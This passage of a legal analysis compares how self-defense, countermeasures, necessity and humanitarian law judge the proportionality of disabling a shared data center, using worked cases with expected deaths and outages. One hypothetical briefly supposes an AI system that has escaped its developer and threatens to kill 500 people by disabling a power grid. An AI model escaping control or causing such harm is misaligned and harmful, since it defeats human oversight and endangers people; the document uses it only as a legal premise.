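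The restrictive result may be too lenient even if its premises are accepted. Biggio and Kastelic say elsewhere in the report that military operations short of an attack may still be directed only at military objectives, which seems to forbid aiming the malware at the civilian data center. That duty comes from Article 48 of the Protocol, which refers to "operations". CCDCOE notes that not everyone accepts this wording as customary law, so the duty is less certain for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel. Other rules forbid operations against medical data, whether or not data counts as an object. The US Defense Department's manual, quoted in *Wired warfare 3.0*, says that even operations short of an attack should not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily.

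The two disputes are also separate. A state could hold that disabling a system is an attack and still deny that data is an object. It would then treat cutting power for three days as an attack, but perhaps not deleting an unused archive.

### From a failed server to an injured patient

An attacker must also count indirect harm. Klonowska and Schmitt limit this duty to harm that the attacker could have foreseen and that results in death, injury or damage. By this standard, the loss of access to bank accounts in Dubai after the Iranian strikes would not count unless it eventually caused physical harm, such as severe hunger. The Yandex customer who could not buy food was closer to suffering such harm.

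In this invented example, a lost service leads to injuries. A hospital keeps its allergy records on a rented server in a data center that an army also uses. A missile destroys the building, and the hospital has no access to the records for 72 hours. During that time 2,000 emergency patients arrive. Of these, 100 have a dangerous drug allergy, and 10 of the 100 are unconscious or too confused to mention it. The staff give 2 of those 10 a drug they are allergic to, and both are injured.

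The law treats each link differently. The broken server is physical damage, which counts in the proportionality assessment unless the whole building is the target. Whether the stopped records system counts depends on the dispute about functionality, and whether the lost files count depends on the dispute about data. The hours that nurses spend telephoning family doctors are an inconvenience and do not count. The injuries to the two patients count even under the restrictive reading, as long as the attacker could foresee such injuries. The disputes therefore matter most for losses that never injure anyone, such as a deleted pension record.

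Foreseeing the injuries is difficult because outsiders rarely know what a data center hosts. Buzatu adds that providers can move work between locations as demand changes, so even good information may soon be out of date. An attacker may have no way of knowing that this hospital uses the building, but that should not excuse ignoring hospitals altogether. An attacker can reasonably expect a large commercial data center serving a capital city to have some medical customers. The death after the cyberattack on London's blood-testing services shows that disrupting medical services can endanger patients.

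The estimate also depends on backups. If the hospital could restore its records after 6 hours instead of 72, only a twelfth as many patients would arrive while the records were unavailable, and the expected number of injuries would fall from 2 to about 0.2. An attacker will therefore misjudge the harm by assuming either that every hospital has a good backup or that none does.

### What "excessive" means

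The attacker then compares the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. Schmitt writes in his Lieber Institute essay that an attack that kills six enemy fighters and seven civilians is not unlawful just because it kills more civilians than fighters. Killing the commander of a major unit could justify considerable civilian harm, while killing a few soldiers far from the front might not justify a single civilian death. Schmitt quotes a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which defines harm as excessive if there is "a significant imbalance" between it and the advantage.

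Extensive harm is therefore not always excessive. An ICRC commentary suggests otherwise, but Schmitt considers it mistaken. The Protocol's wording supports him because it measures harm only "in relation to" the advantage. Humanitarian law sets no fixed limit on the harm, whereas the plea of necessity does if read literally. If a data center directs the air defenses in a decisive battle, an attacker might lawfully destroy it even though dozens of clinics will close for weeks. If the data center instead holds one of several copies of old reconnaissance photographs, killing a single night guard could be excessive.

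"Significant imbalance" gives an adviser a general guide but no numerical threshold. There is no agreed way to weigh a month of an army's planning software against a patient's life, so two honest commanders could disagree over most cases between these extremes. For a war crime, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires the harm to be "clearly excessive", so an attack can break humanitarian law without being a war crime under the Statute.

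### How backups reduce the military advantage

The military advantage is what the attacker expects from the attack as a whole. The United Kingdom took this position when it ratified the Protocol, and Schmitt regards it as well-accepted custom. He gives the example of an army that bombs air defenses in one area so that the enemy will move its forces there, then attacks somewhere else. The bombing helps the army mainly by misleading the enemy, not by destroying equipment. Similarly, the advantage of disabling a data center could be an hour of confusion that lets aircraft reach an ammunition depot.

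That advantage shrinks if the enemy's army can keep operating elsewhere, for example by using other copies of its data. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying advanced chips the army needs to run and update its AI systems could bring a considerable advantage. The army may have nowhere else to run those systems.

Suppose an army keeps the same intelligence files in three commercial data centers, and the attacker expects a strike on each to kill 5 hospital patients. Destroying only one data center would kill 5 patients and barely slow the army, so it would probably be excessive. Striking all three on the same night, as one attack, would deprive the army of the files. The attacker could count the much greater advantage of doing so, but would also have to count all 15 deaths. It may not justify a single strike by weighing the advantage of all three against only 5 deaths.

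### Counting harm attack by attack

Under Schmitt's rule, civilian harm is not added up across separate attacks, though one attack may consist of several strikes. The Protocol's wording supports this rule because it prohibits "an attack" that would cause excessive harm. The rule is also practical, since a commander can estimate the effects of one attack much better than those of a war.

Critics object that attacks can together produce an unacceptable result even if each is acceptable on its own. In *Kupreškić* (2000), judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that repeated attacks, each of doubtful legality, might together break the law. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor replied that lawful attacks do not amount to a crime merely because they accumulate.

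Ten proportionate attacks can make a disproportionate campaign, so the critics have a point. Harm and advantage do not simply add up, because networks fail unevenly. A city might have ten payment companies, each in a data center that the army also uses. After each of the first nine attacks, customers switch to a company that still works, so they suffer only inconvenience, which does not count in the proportionality assessment. After the tenth, they have no company left to switch to and cannot buy food.

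A supporter of the current rule can answer that the attacker must judge the tenth attack knowing that nine companies are already gone, and must therefore count the hunger. That is a good answer if the attacker keeps track of what it has destroyed and can foresee the collapse. But it still attributes all the harm to the last attack, although the first nine made that harm possible. It also fails if two units strike the last two companies on the same day, each assuming that the other company will survive. Under O'Meara's test for self-defense, the whole operation's harm would count, but only against a state that relies on self-defense.

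### Precautions in attack

Even if the expected harm is not excessive, Article 57 of the Protocol requires the attacker to take feasible precautions to avoid or minimize it. If a missile and a cyber operation would bring the same military advantage, but the missile would kill 5 people and the cyber operation would kill nobody, the attacker must use the cyber operation if it can. This applies even if the advantage would easily outweigh 5 deaths.

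According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the component view requires attackers to use a cyber operation or a partial strike against a data center where feasible. States that hold the whole-object view must still protect civilian staff and people nearby. A cyber operation would usually spare the staff, so the duty to minimize harm could require one under both views.

The gentler method has to be feasible and achieve what the attacker needs. Hackers may need months to get into a network, and the army may restore its access within hours. A six-hour outage may be enough if the attacker only needs the army's software to fail during one night's assault, but it is not a real alternative to a missile if the attacker needs to disrupt a campaign that will last all winter.

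Article 57(3) also requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives for a similar advantage to choose the one that endangers civilians and civilian objects least. Biggio and Kastelic point out that if data is an object, this choice is wider, because the army's files are a possible target separate from the building. The attacker may then have to delete the files instead of destroying the servers.

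The restrictive reading of "attack" has an odd result. A state that holds it might replace a missile strike with a remote shutdown, which is safer for the staff. But because the state does not regard the shutdown as an attack, it would not have to weigh the other tenants' losses, and it might keep the whole building offline for a month when an hour would have been enough. Only the duty of constant care would limit the shutdown, and that duty does not define how much harm is excessive.

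The attacker must also give effective advance warning if circumstances permit. A day's notice would let staff leave and hospitals copy their records, but it would also let the army copy its files. Warning is easier to give when the target is hardware the army cannot move in a day, such as a large hall of AI chips. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, for example if a hospital announces that it has just moved its intensive-care systems into the building.

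## Who judges proportionality, when and on what evidence

The acting state judges its own takedown first, usually in secret and often in a hurry. Other governments react within days, and a court may rule years later or never. The International Court of Justice did not rule until 2003 on whether the United States had acted lawfully when it attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. Outsiders usually know how much harm a takedown did by the time they judge it, and the four rules differ on how much that knowledge should affect the judgment.

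### Expected harm and actual harm

Under humanitarian law, a reviewer must judge proportionality by what the people who planned, approved and carried out the attack expected at the time. Schmitt explains in his Lieber Institute essay that the actual results count only as evidence of what those people believed or should have believed. The American and Canadian military manuals take the same approach. Under the Canadian manual, reviewers must also allow for the urgent and difficult conditions in which commanders decide.

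Suppose an attacker expects 2 civilians to die when it disables an army's data center, but 40 die because a hospital's backup unexpectedly fails. The attack may still have been lawful, though the 40 deaths give a reviewer good reason to ask whether the estimate of 2 was reasonable. If the attacker had expected 40 deaths for a trivial advantage, the attack would have been unlawful even if, by luck, nobody died.

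Actual results matter more in self-defense because, as Roscini (2026) explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, a response must remain necessary and proportionate for as long as it lasts. If a state plans a three-day power cut and learns on the first evening that patients are dying, it has to reconsider. On Schmitt's account, the deaths matter if a less harmful option would now work, while on O'Meara's they could make the power cut disproportionate even if no such option exists. When the International Court of Justice assessed the second American attack on the platforms, it looked at what the whole operation had destroyed.

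A countermeasure is compared with an injury the acting state has already suffered, so the injury is always a matter of fact. The countermeasure's effects can be actual or expected. In the Danube case, the Court considered the diversion's continuing effects on the Szigetköz. In *Air Service*, the American ban had never started, so the tribunal could only consider what the French airlines would have lost. If disabling a data center does more harm than forecast, the acting state probably cannot rely on the forecast for long, since it can restore the power.

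A state that pleads necessity acts against a peril that has not yet happened, and it may rely on the evidence reasonably available at the time. The Commission's commentary makes this allowance for evidence of the peril, but does not clearly extend it to evidence of the harm the act will do to others. A host state could therefore argue that a reasonable forecast of that harm is no defense if the takedown closed its hospitals. The acting state could reply that the commentary calls for a "reasonable assessment of the competing interests", which a government can only make before it acts. None of the leading cases settles this question.

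### How closely a court would look

The best-known standard in humanitarian law comes from *Galić*, a case before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia about the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who used the available information sensibly, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. An attacker without a customer list therefore doesn't have to know what only the provider knows, but it should check whether local hospitals name the provider in public contracts. To convict an individual, a prosecutor must also prove that the accused launched the attack willfully, knowing of circumstances that made excessive casualties likely.

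In *Oil Platforms*, the Court held that the necessity requirement in self-defense is "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. The Court was discussing whether force was necessary at all, so its holding need not conflict with the wide margin that Schmitt gives a defender in judging which options are feasible. A state should expect less latitude on whether force was necessary.

A state that claims self-defense should expect to have to prove its facts. When the United States blamed Iran for a missile that hit the tanker *Sea Isle City*, the International Court of Justice examined the evidence closely and found the satellite images too unclear to show Iranian missile equipment in the area. A Kuwaiti officer testified ten years later that he had seen a missile pass overhead, but he had seen neither the launch nor the impact, and the English and Arabic versions of his statement differed.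 The Court did not decide who had fired the missile. Because the United States had the burden of proof, its claim failed for insufficient evidence.

A state that traces an attack to a data center should save the network logs and record its reasons for trusting them before it acts, because a missile strike could destroy the servers holding evidence that would have confirmed its account.

According to the commentary, a state that takes countermeasures based on its own view of the facts does so "at its own risk", and the same is true of the other justifications. In the Danube case, the Court held that a state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

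Courts have required less evidence about the amount of harm. The parties in *Air Service* did not give the tribunal enough evidence to settle proportionality either way, so it relied on a "very approximative appreciation" and upheld the American ban. Missing evidence did defeat the United States in *Oil Platforms*. This may be because the evidence missing there concerned whether Iran had attacked at all, and not just how the losses compared, as in *Air Service*.

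An adviser can reasonably conclude that the attacker's identity needs firm proof, but that the harm can be estimated as a range. A range of 2 to 6 deaths is usable, while 2 to 600 is too wide for most comparisons. A court might also want more precision about harm to patients than the *Air Service* tribunal wanted about airline revenue.

### When the acting state is honestly wrong

Suppose analysts trace an attack on the acting state's hospitals to a foreign data center, and the state cuts the building's power. Investigators later find that the attackers had only routed their traffic through a rented server there and that, unknown to anyone in the acting state, the building held the records of a chain of clinics. The state was wrong about the source of the attack and about the harm its response would do.

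If humanitarian law applied, an honest and reasonable mistake would probably not make the attack unlawful, though lawyers do not fully agree on this. *Mistakes in War* (2024) reports that after US aircraft hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 service members but called the strike a "tragic accident" and found no war crime.

Earlier mistakes can affect how reasonable a later one is. In the lecture *'Mistakes' in War*, Hathaway (2024) drew on the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties to argue that such mistakes are far more common than people generally acknowledge, and that some are predictable because the military does too little to learn from earlier ones. A state that has already overlooked hospital systems in two data centers would find it hard to call a third oversight reasonable.

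Lawyers disagree more about mistaken self-defense. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", which on a strict reading gives a state no right to respond to an attack it wrongly believes is occurring. The commentary's statement about risk supports that reading. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* instead accepts a reasonable judgment based on the information available at the time. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested a narrower exception, for honest and reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions. That exception would rarely help a state that disables a data center, because the planners usually have days to decide rather than the minutes the *Vincennes* crew had.

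Scholars also disagree about whether unintentionally harming a state can breach the ban on force. Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* concludes that the law is unclear. Milanovic and Russell Buchan think the ban does not depend on intent, while Christian Henderson considers intent essential. Erin Pobjie finds that the Charter's text suggests the act must be intended but does not settle whether the state must also intend its effects.

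Governments have been cautious about calling accidental damage a use of force. On May 29, 2026, a Russian drone hit an apartment building in Galați, Romania, and injured two people. Romania's president suggested that Ukrainian air defenses had probably knocked it off course. When Just Security published its analysis the following month, no state had accused Russia of breaching the ban on force over the incident. If a takedown accidentally wrecked equipment in a third state's power grid, that state might also struggle to call it a use of force. It could still complain that its sovereignty had been violated, and Schmitt thinks even a reasonable mistake probably wouldn't excuse the violation.

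The power cut in the example would not be justified as a countermeasure if the host state had done nothing wrong, however convincing the analysts' evidence looked. It might still be justified as an act of necessity, despite the mistake about the source, if the evidence had clearly pointed to the building. The clinics are harder to assess under either rule. The acting state could cite the rough estimate in *Air Service*, but leaving out a whole group of victims is different from estimating roughly. According to Hernández Páez's *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (2024), the implications of such mistakes for state responsibility are not yet fully worked out, so an adviser cannot promise that good faith will protect the state.

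### Estimates made with AI

AI tools might prevent some of these mistakes. Roscini suggests that they could forecast whether measures short of force would stop an attack, simulate the chain of effects from a strike, and estimate damage from satellite images. For a shared data center, they would probably be most useful for predicting which services would fail together, because software can quickly search years of outage reports, contracts and network records.

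Such tools could also raise the standard a state has to meet. A defender must use the information reasonably available, so Roscini argues that states will have to consider more information as AI makes more of it available. If a program could have identified in an hour which hospitals used the data center, the state could hardly claim that it had no time to check.

The tools also make mistakes. Roscini cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. It apparently produced false positives in 10% of cases during testing, and Israel used it with limited human supervision. An error rate like this matters more when targets are rare. Suppose a data center has 1,000 customers, of whom 10 are military, and a tool flags all 10 but also flags 10% of the 990 civilian customers. It flags 109 customers in total, and 99 of them are civilian.

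An enemy can make a model's estimates less reliable by tampering with its data or disguising where an attack comes from. States have also suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in such different circumstances that a model may learn little from comparing them. Cloud outages are much more common, so a model's estimate of lost services deserves more trust than its forecast of whether a government will attack again.

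Some writers argue that better forecasts should let states defend themselves earlier. Roscini replies that a high probability is not certainty and that a longer warning also gives a state more time to try peaceful means.

Roscini's main objection is that programmers may be unable to turn "reasonable" and "excessive" into code. Part of this objection is out of date, because it relies on a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross for the view that AI cannot reason abstractly, and current models can. But states have never agreed on a threshold for excessive harm, and even a model that argues well about such harm cannot supply one.

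The state also has to explain its decision afterwards. People tend to defer to a computer's recommendation, and if nobody can reconstruct the reasons for it, the state will struggle to satisfy an objective test. Roscini therefore thinks a system should give its grounds, not just report a 90% likelihood of attack. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a state remains responsible for its autonomous weapons because a commander must authorize their use. It attributes the difficulty in assigning responsibility to humanitarian law's unclear treatment of mistakes, a problem older than AI.

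### Errors to look for in the record

A reviewer can often tell from the file alone that somebody has applied the wrong test.

| Error | How it shows in the record |
|---|---|
| Demanding equal damage in self-defense | The file compares both sides' losses but does not identify what would stop the attack |
| Using expected benefit in place of injury for countermeasures | The calculation relies on future attacks prevented and gives no dated account of harm already suffered |
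| Counting only the acting state's interests in necessity | The file has pages on the peril and a line or two on the host state's hospitals and banks |
| Treating an unknown customer list as zero harm | "No known civilian users" in the intelligence report becomes a 0 in the estimate |
| Striking in order to find out what a data center does | The order gives information as an aim, or all the evidence of military use dates from after the strike |

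An assessment of a self-defense claim can include a comparison of losses. Roscini treats this comparison as a check on whether a response has gone beyond defense, so it is a mistake to rely on it alone.

Because self-defense and humanitarian law both involve judging expected results, a government can easily include expected benefit in a countermeasures file by mistake. It needs to state the injury first, even if it also considers what would make the wrongdoer comply. A clearly disproportionate measure can also damage the state's case because, according to the commentary, it may suggest that the real aim was punishment, which is not a permitted purpose of countermeasures.

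For necessity, a simple check is whether a lawyer for the host state would find that state's main losses somewhere in the file.

Unknown customers also need an estimate. If analysts have identified 700 of a building's 1,000 customers and 7 of those are medical, a similar share of the other 300 would be about 3. The evidence gives no reason to assume that none of the 300 are medical. The actual share may differ, since a hospital might take more care than a shop to hide where it keeps its data, so the reviewer should ask for a range around 3.

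Evidence found after an attack cannot show what the attacker knew when it fired. Iran openly said it struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf to find out what they were used for, but reliance on later evidence is usually less obvious. In 1987, for example, American forces fired on the Iranian platforms and then boarded and searched them. Such evidence might still help a state in court, because the International Court of Justice required the United States to show that the platforms were in fact a legitimate military target. But humanitarian law separately requires the attacker to check beforehand, and later evidence would not make up for a failure to do so.

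## The four tests applied to the same data center

The four rules measure harm against different things, and they do not all count the same people or the same losses.

| Rule | What harm is compared with | Do users in the host state count? | Do users in third states count? | Does lost service count? | Is harm weighed or capped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | The harm from other options that would also stop the attack | Yes, in choosing between options; O'Meara also counts the total | Yes, on the same terms; O'Meara also counts their states' interests | Yes | Neither, on Schmitt's view, if only one option works; weighed on O'Meara's |
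| Countermeasures | The injury the acting state has already suffered | Yes, as part of the host state's loss | Possibly; the commentary allows it without clearly requiring it | Yes | Weighed, with human rights as an outer limit |
| Necessity | Nothing, read literally; on the other reading, the danger averted | Only if a state's essential interest suffers, or in choosing the least harmful way | The same, if the acting state owes their state an obligation | Yes, if the service is essential enough | Capped if read literally; otherwise weighed |
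| Humanitarian law | The military advantage expected from the attack | Yes, as civilians | Yes, as civilians | Disputed, unless death, injury or damage follows | Weighed, but only if the target is a military objective |

The hypothetical data center in host state H illustrates how these differences matter in practice. Option 1 suspends the AI system and interrupts 400 other servers for six hours. Option 2 cuts off the whole building for 72 hours, with 2 expected deaths. Option 3 is a missile strike, with 12 expected deaths. The building's customers include 12 hospitals in H and the company that handles 60% of card payments in third state T. Each rule applies under different facts, so the examples below change the AI system's role but keep the building the same.

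### H's army attacks from the building

Suppose H's army runs the AI system and is using it to shut down the acting state's power grid. About 500 people will die over the next three days unless the system stops, and engineers need those three days to secure the grid.

If option 1 is reliable, it stops the attack without force, so the acting state has no right to use force. The suspension may still violate H's sovereignty, but H's attack is a wrongful act, so the acting state may respond with a countermeasure. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 21, self-defense can also excuse some breaches other than the use of force.

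If the acting state cannot get into the provider's network, option 2 is the least harmful measure that would work, and Schmitt's account requires nothing more. O'Meara would also weigh the total harm, but 2 expected deaths and three days of outages are unlikely to be excessive when 500 lives are at stake. If a power cut would work, the missile fails on both accounts because it adds 10 expected deaths for no defensive gain. The missile becomes the only effective option if the army has generators and network links that the acting state cannot reach. In that case, 12 expected deaths would probably still satisfy O'Meara's test, given the 500 lives at stake.

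At these numbers, the dispute between Schmitt and O'Meara makes no difference. If the attack threatened about 10 people instead of 500 and nothing else worked, Schmitt would still find the missile proportionate in self-defense, but O'Meara probably would not.

T's position is less certain. Margulies (2020) argues in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* that a response can be proportionate toward the attacker but still disproportionate if it spills over into an uninvolved country. The article's example is a neutral state whose people use servers in the attacker's territory, which is T's situation. Margulies adds that unintended spillover onto a third state's networks would be an unlawful use of force against that state. That seems too strong for an outage that breaks nothing in T, though T could cite Norway's view that sabotaging a banking system may amount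 to force.

### H knew about the attacks and did nothing

In this version, a criminal group runs the AI system. H has known this for weeks and could have evicted the group, but has ignored the acting state's demands. H's failure to act is assumed to breach a binding duty of due diligence. The system has cut off 8 of the acting state's hospitals from their records for three days, and one patient has died.

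A countermeasure may not involve force, however large the injury, so the missile is not allowed. Option 1 is easy to justify. It takes the criminals offline, and unrelated customers, none of them hospitals, lose 2,400 server-hours. The injury it responds to included a death.

Option 2 is harder. The acting state has lost 24 hospital-days of records (8 hospitals for three days), and H would lose 36 (12 hospitals for three days), so by that measure the response is 50% larger than the injury. Margulies would not reject the response because of that gap alone. He reads *Air Service* as giving the injured state a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference in choosing its response. A state needs this margin because it can't match an injury exactly. If it had to avoid any excess, it would aim low, and a weak response might not persuade the wrongdoer to stop.

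But the building's other customers would also lose about 2.7 million server-hours, and T would lose most of its card payments. H's own wrong was failing to stop criminals, which is less grave than attacking hospitals itself. Because two deaths are expected, option 2 might also violate the prohibition on countermeasures that affect fundamental human rights. Australia and Norway judge force by its effects, and under their views an outage across hospitals and payments might count as force, which would rule it out as a countermeasure. Option 2 is therefore probably unlawful, even if option 1 is unavailable.

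The acting state might reply that milder pressure will not change H's conduct. The Commission's reading leaves little room for that argument, and a World Trade Organization arbitrator read the Articles the same way. According to a United Nations summary, the arbitrator noted in two 2009 decisions on American cotton subsidies that the Articles distinguish the purpose of countermeasures from their permitted level.

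### H is blameless

Now the AI system has escaped from its developer, and H has tried and failed to stop it. The system will probably kill 500 people in the acting state by disabling the power grid.

The plea of necessity should cover option 1 if the acting state can carry it out only by breaking into the provider's network, unless the provider would lawfully suspend the servers itself. Losing 400 servers for six hours does not seriously impair anyone's essential interests. On the better view, the missile is again excluded.

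The result for option 2 depends on how many hospitals H has, which the list of harms does not include. If H has 150, losing the records of 12 of them (8%) for three days would be terrible for some patients, but it would not leave H's health service largely dysfunctional, which is one plausible test of serious impairment. If H had only 14 hospitals, the literal reading would rule out option 2 at once.

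With 150 hospitals, the bigger obstacle is the harm to T, which hosts none of the servers. Losing 60% of card payments for three days could seriously impair an essential interest of T, especially if few people there carry cash. Whether T's interests count is disputed, since stopping a private company's servers in H may breach no obligation to T. If they do count, the result depends on a second dispute, between the ceiling and balance readings. Option 2 probably fails on the ceiling reading but succeeds on the balance reading, because T's shoppers are in much less danger than the acting state's population.

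An adviser could therefore approve or reject the same power cut without misreading anything, depending on the answers to those two questions.

### The states are at war, but no army uses the building

Finally, suppose the acting state and H are fighting each other. A private company is training the AI system, and the acting state fears what the system may become. There is no evidence that H's army uses or will use the building.

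The data center is then a civilian object, so the missile strike and option 2 are both unlawful, whether or not the expected deaths would be proportionate. Option 2 cuts the power without breaking any equipment, but according to Biggio and Kastelic, even the restrictive interpretation of "attack" that some governments hold covers an operation if death or injury is a reasonably foreseeable result. The adviser expects 2 patients to die, so option 2 is an attack on either interpretation.

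Governments disagree about whether option 1 is an attack. Under France's broad definition, it would be an unlawful attack on a civilian object, while Israel would not call it an attack because it injures nobody and causes no physical damage. A party to Additional Protocol I would still have to explain why it directed a military operation at something other than a military objective.

### The results together

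| Facts | Option 1: remote suspension | Option 2: 72-hour cut | Option 3: missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| H's army commits an armed attack (self-defense) | Lawful | Lawful if option 1 would not work; T may object | Lawful only if nothing gentler would work and the strike also passes humanitarian law |
| H knowingly tolerates the harm (countermeasures) | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Excluded |
| H is blameless (necessity) | Excused if there is no lawful alternative | Disputed, mainly because of T's card payments | Excluded, on the better view |
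| War, with no military use of the building (humanitarian law) | Disputed | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The 2 expected deaths under option 2 have a different effect in each test. In self-defense, they are acceptable if nothing less harmful would work. In the countermeasures test, they are one reason the countermeasure fails. In necessity, they hardly affect the ceiling, because a few deaths may not impair a state's essential interests. In humanitarian law, they make the power cut an attack for governments with a restrictive view of what counts as an attack.

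### Hospitals with working backups

Suppose all 12 hospitals can switch within minutes to a copy of their records stored elsewhere, so the adviser no longer expects any patients to die.

The self-defense results stay the same, although the case against the missile gets stronger because the comparison is now 10 deaths against none. The countermeasure result changes most. Without the deaths and the lost hospital-days, option 2 makes H's businesses lose three days of service in response to an injury that cut off hospitals and killed someone. That is at least arguably lawful, provided no gentler measure would work and the outage does not count as force. Margulies would still count some of the businesses' losses as irreversible. For example, a temporary shutdown of a financial network can make investors miss trades they can never recover.

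Under the plea of necessity, H's hospitals were not the main obstacle, so the dispute over T remains.

Because option 2 would now involve no expected deaths and no physical damage, governments that hold the restrictive view would no longer consider it an attack under humanitarian law. The verdict on it therefore changes from prohibited to disputed, the same as for option 1. Oddly, the hospitals' good planning would leave the building's other tenants with less protection.

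### Card payments in H instead of T

If the processor handled 60% of card payments in H and none in T, the number of people affected might be the same, but some of the four tests would give different results.

Humanitarian law protects civilians in both countries, so its analysis would not change. In self-defense, Schmitt's comparison would also stay the same, but O'Meara would no longer have a neutral state's interests to consider. T would also lose any separate claim against the acting state.

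Under the countermeasures rule, the loss now clearly counts because it falls on the wrongdoing state. H would lose 36 hospital-days and most of its card payments in return for 24 hospital-days, which makes option 2 even harder to defend. Margulies argues that a countermeasure should not harm an interest markedly more important than the one the wrongdoer harmed. For example, disrupting French financial networks over a dispute about aircraft sizes would have failed that test. Payments are not clearly more important than hospital records, so the problem here is more the amount of harm than its kind.

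The plea of necessity also becomes harder to make. The acting state plainly owes H an obligation, which removes the doubt about whose interests count. Option 2 probably fails on the ceiling reading, but the balance reading still allows it, because 500 lives outweigh three days of card payments in H just as they do in T.

### Little injury so far

Suppose the AI system has done nothing worse to the acting state than take a city's parking website offline for an afternoon, but the future danger is unchanged.

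Option 2 would now be plainly disproportionate as a countermeasure. Even option 1 needs some care, because it would take 400 unrelated servers offline for six hours in response to a few hours without a parking website. The acting state could probably justify suspending the criminals' own servers, but it should look for a way to spare the other 400.

The other three rules depend on what will happen next. A state facing an armed attack that is about to kill 500 people does not have to wait for the first death, at least if the attack has already begun or the state accepts anticipatory self-defense. The plea of necessity also concerns a future peril, but the acting state has less evidence of that peril if the system has only disabled a parking website. Past injury to the acting state is irrelevant under humanitarian law.

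### H's army uses 5% of the servers

In the wartime case, suppose H's army takes over the AI system and uses its 2,000 servers to select targets. This changes all three verdicts, even though nothing about the other 38,000 servers has changed.

Most lawyers think the army's 5% makes the whole building a military objective. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that an army's decision to share a building with civilian services could itself raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or increases the foreseeable harm to civilians. At best, this would let the tenants blame the army as well as the attacker.

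Option 1 is now lawful on any view because it disables a military target and does little harm to anyone else. Option 2 is an attack because it is expected to kill two people, but the acting state may now weigh those deaths against the advantage of stopping the targeting software for three days. During a major offensive, the deaths would probably not be excessive.

Whether the missile strike is proportionate depends on more disputed points. On the component view, the attacker must count the destruction of the civilian servers, which outnumber the military ones 19 to 1, and the lost data if data is an object. On the whole-object view, it counts neither. The American version of that view, as Just Security describes it, covers at least indivisible objects. Almost any server hall is indivisible when the weapon is a missile, especially since fire can spread through it, but not when the weapon is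 a cyber operation, so the choice of weapon could affect how much civilian property an attacker has to count.

The deaths probably matter more than this dispute. If the army could move its software to another site within an hour, 12 deaths would be hard to justify on any view. If it had no other suitable chips and was using the software to direct a decisive battle, the deaths alone might not be excessive, but adding the 38,000 wrecked servers could make the attack excessive on the component view. Either way, the attacker must choose option 1 or 2 if one of them is feasible and offers a similar advantage. The missile is worth considering only if the attacker needs the chips disabled for much longer than 72 hours.

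The same test applies to the missile in the self-defense case, since H's army was using the building there too. The army's use of the building matters less under the rules on necessity and countermeasures. Under the plea of necessity, H could argue that shutting down its army's servers seriously impairs its security, which would be another essential interest. The measure of injury for a countermeasure does not change.

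### Whether the tests share a duty of precaution

Option 1 does at least as well as the other two in every row, which suggests that the rules have something in common. Schmitt's essay for the Lieber Institute quotes a judgment of Israel's Supreme Court that is useful here, although it concerns military occupation. The court asked whether a measure fits its goal, whether it is the least harmful measure that would achieve it, and whether its harm is proportionate to its benefit.

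All four rules require some fit between the takedown and a permitted aim. Self-defense, necessity and humanitarian law also include a fairly clear preference for the least harmful effective option. The countermeasures rule has a weaker version of this preference, based on the priority given to reversible measures and the award against Mexico's soft-drink tax. The rules differ most on the comparison of harm and benefit.

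Margulies argues that the common element is a legal duty to take feasible precautions. Humanitarian law states this duty expressly, and he holds that it is also inherent in the proportionality rules for self-defense and countermeasures. He does not discuss necessity. He reasons that a state may have to respond to a cyber operation within seconds, perhaps with autonomous software, and that a fast response through connected networks can easily hurt bystanders. If the state can feasibly reduce that harm and still get the same benefit, the avoidable harm is excessive. A countermeasure that causes twice as much inconvenience as it needs to would therefore be unlawful, even if the injured state could otherwise have justified the larger amount.

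The article groups these precautions into four kinds. A state should map an adversary's network in advance, have more than one system check an autonomous tool's decisions, help repair the damage it causes, and review how its tools perform. It would also help third states with repairs, and timely repairs would reduce the harm that counts against the response. For option 2, the acting state might give T's payment company a way to restart on servers elsewhere, though losses from before the restart would still count.

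Margulies admits that the duty to take precautions is not yet law outside armed conflict. He makes a narrower claim about existing law, that precautions are evidence that a response was proportionate and that a state that takes them deserves more deference. In the countermeasures case, taking precautions could decide whether causing 36 hospital-days in return for 24 is judged proportionate.

Even this narrower claim goes beyond *Air Service*. The tribunal was lenient because it lacked evidence, and did not ask how careful the United States had been. But it makes sense that a state would be more believable if it had mapped the building and warned the hospitals.

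The duty to map networks is meant to protect H's patients, but it could require an intrusion into the systems they depend on. Margulies would make espionage compulsory where it is feasible, so even before any dispute arose, the acting state might have to break into a commercial provider that holds hospital records. France and the African Union would regard that as a violation of H's sovereignty.

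Schmitt warns against a different mistake, giving proportionality the same meaning in every body of law. The worked cases show how much harm that could do. An adviser who applied humanitarian law's comparison with expected benefit to countermeasures would approve option 2 because of the deaths it might prevent next month, even if the only injury so far was the disruption of a parking website. An adviser who applied the countermeasures test to self-defense might forbid a state from stopping an attack until enough people had died.

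Margulies and Schmitt disagree less than this suggests. Schmitt already requires a defender to choose the least harmful feasible option, so in self-defense a duty of precaution mainly adds preparation beforehand and repairs afterwards. The duty also doesn't help when only option 2 would work. The four rules then give four different answers, and taking precautions doesn't help an adviser decide whether to compare the remaining harm with an attack, a past injury, a ceiling or a military advantage.

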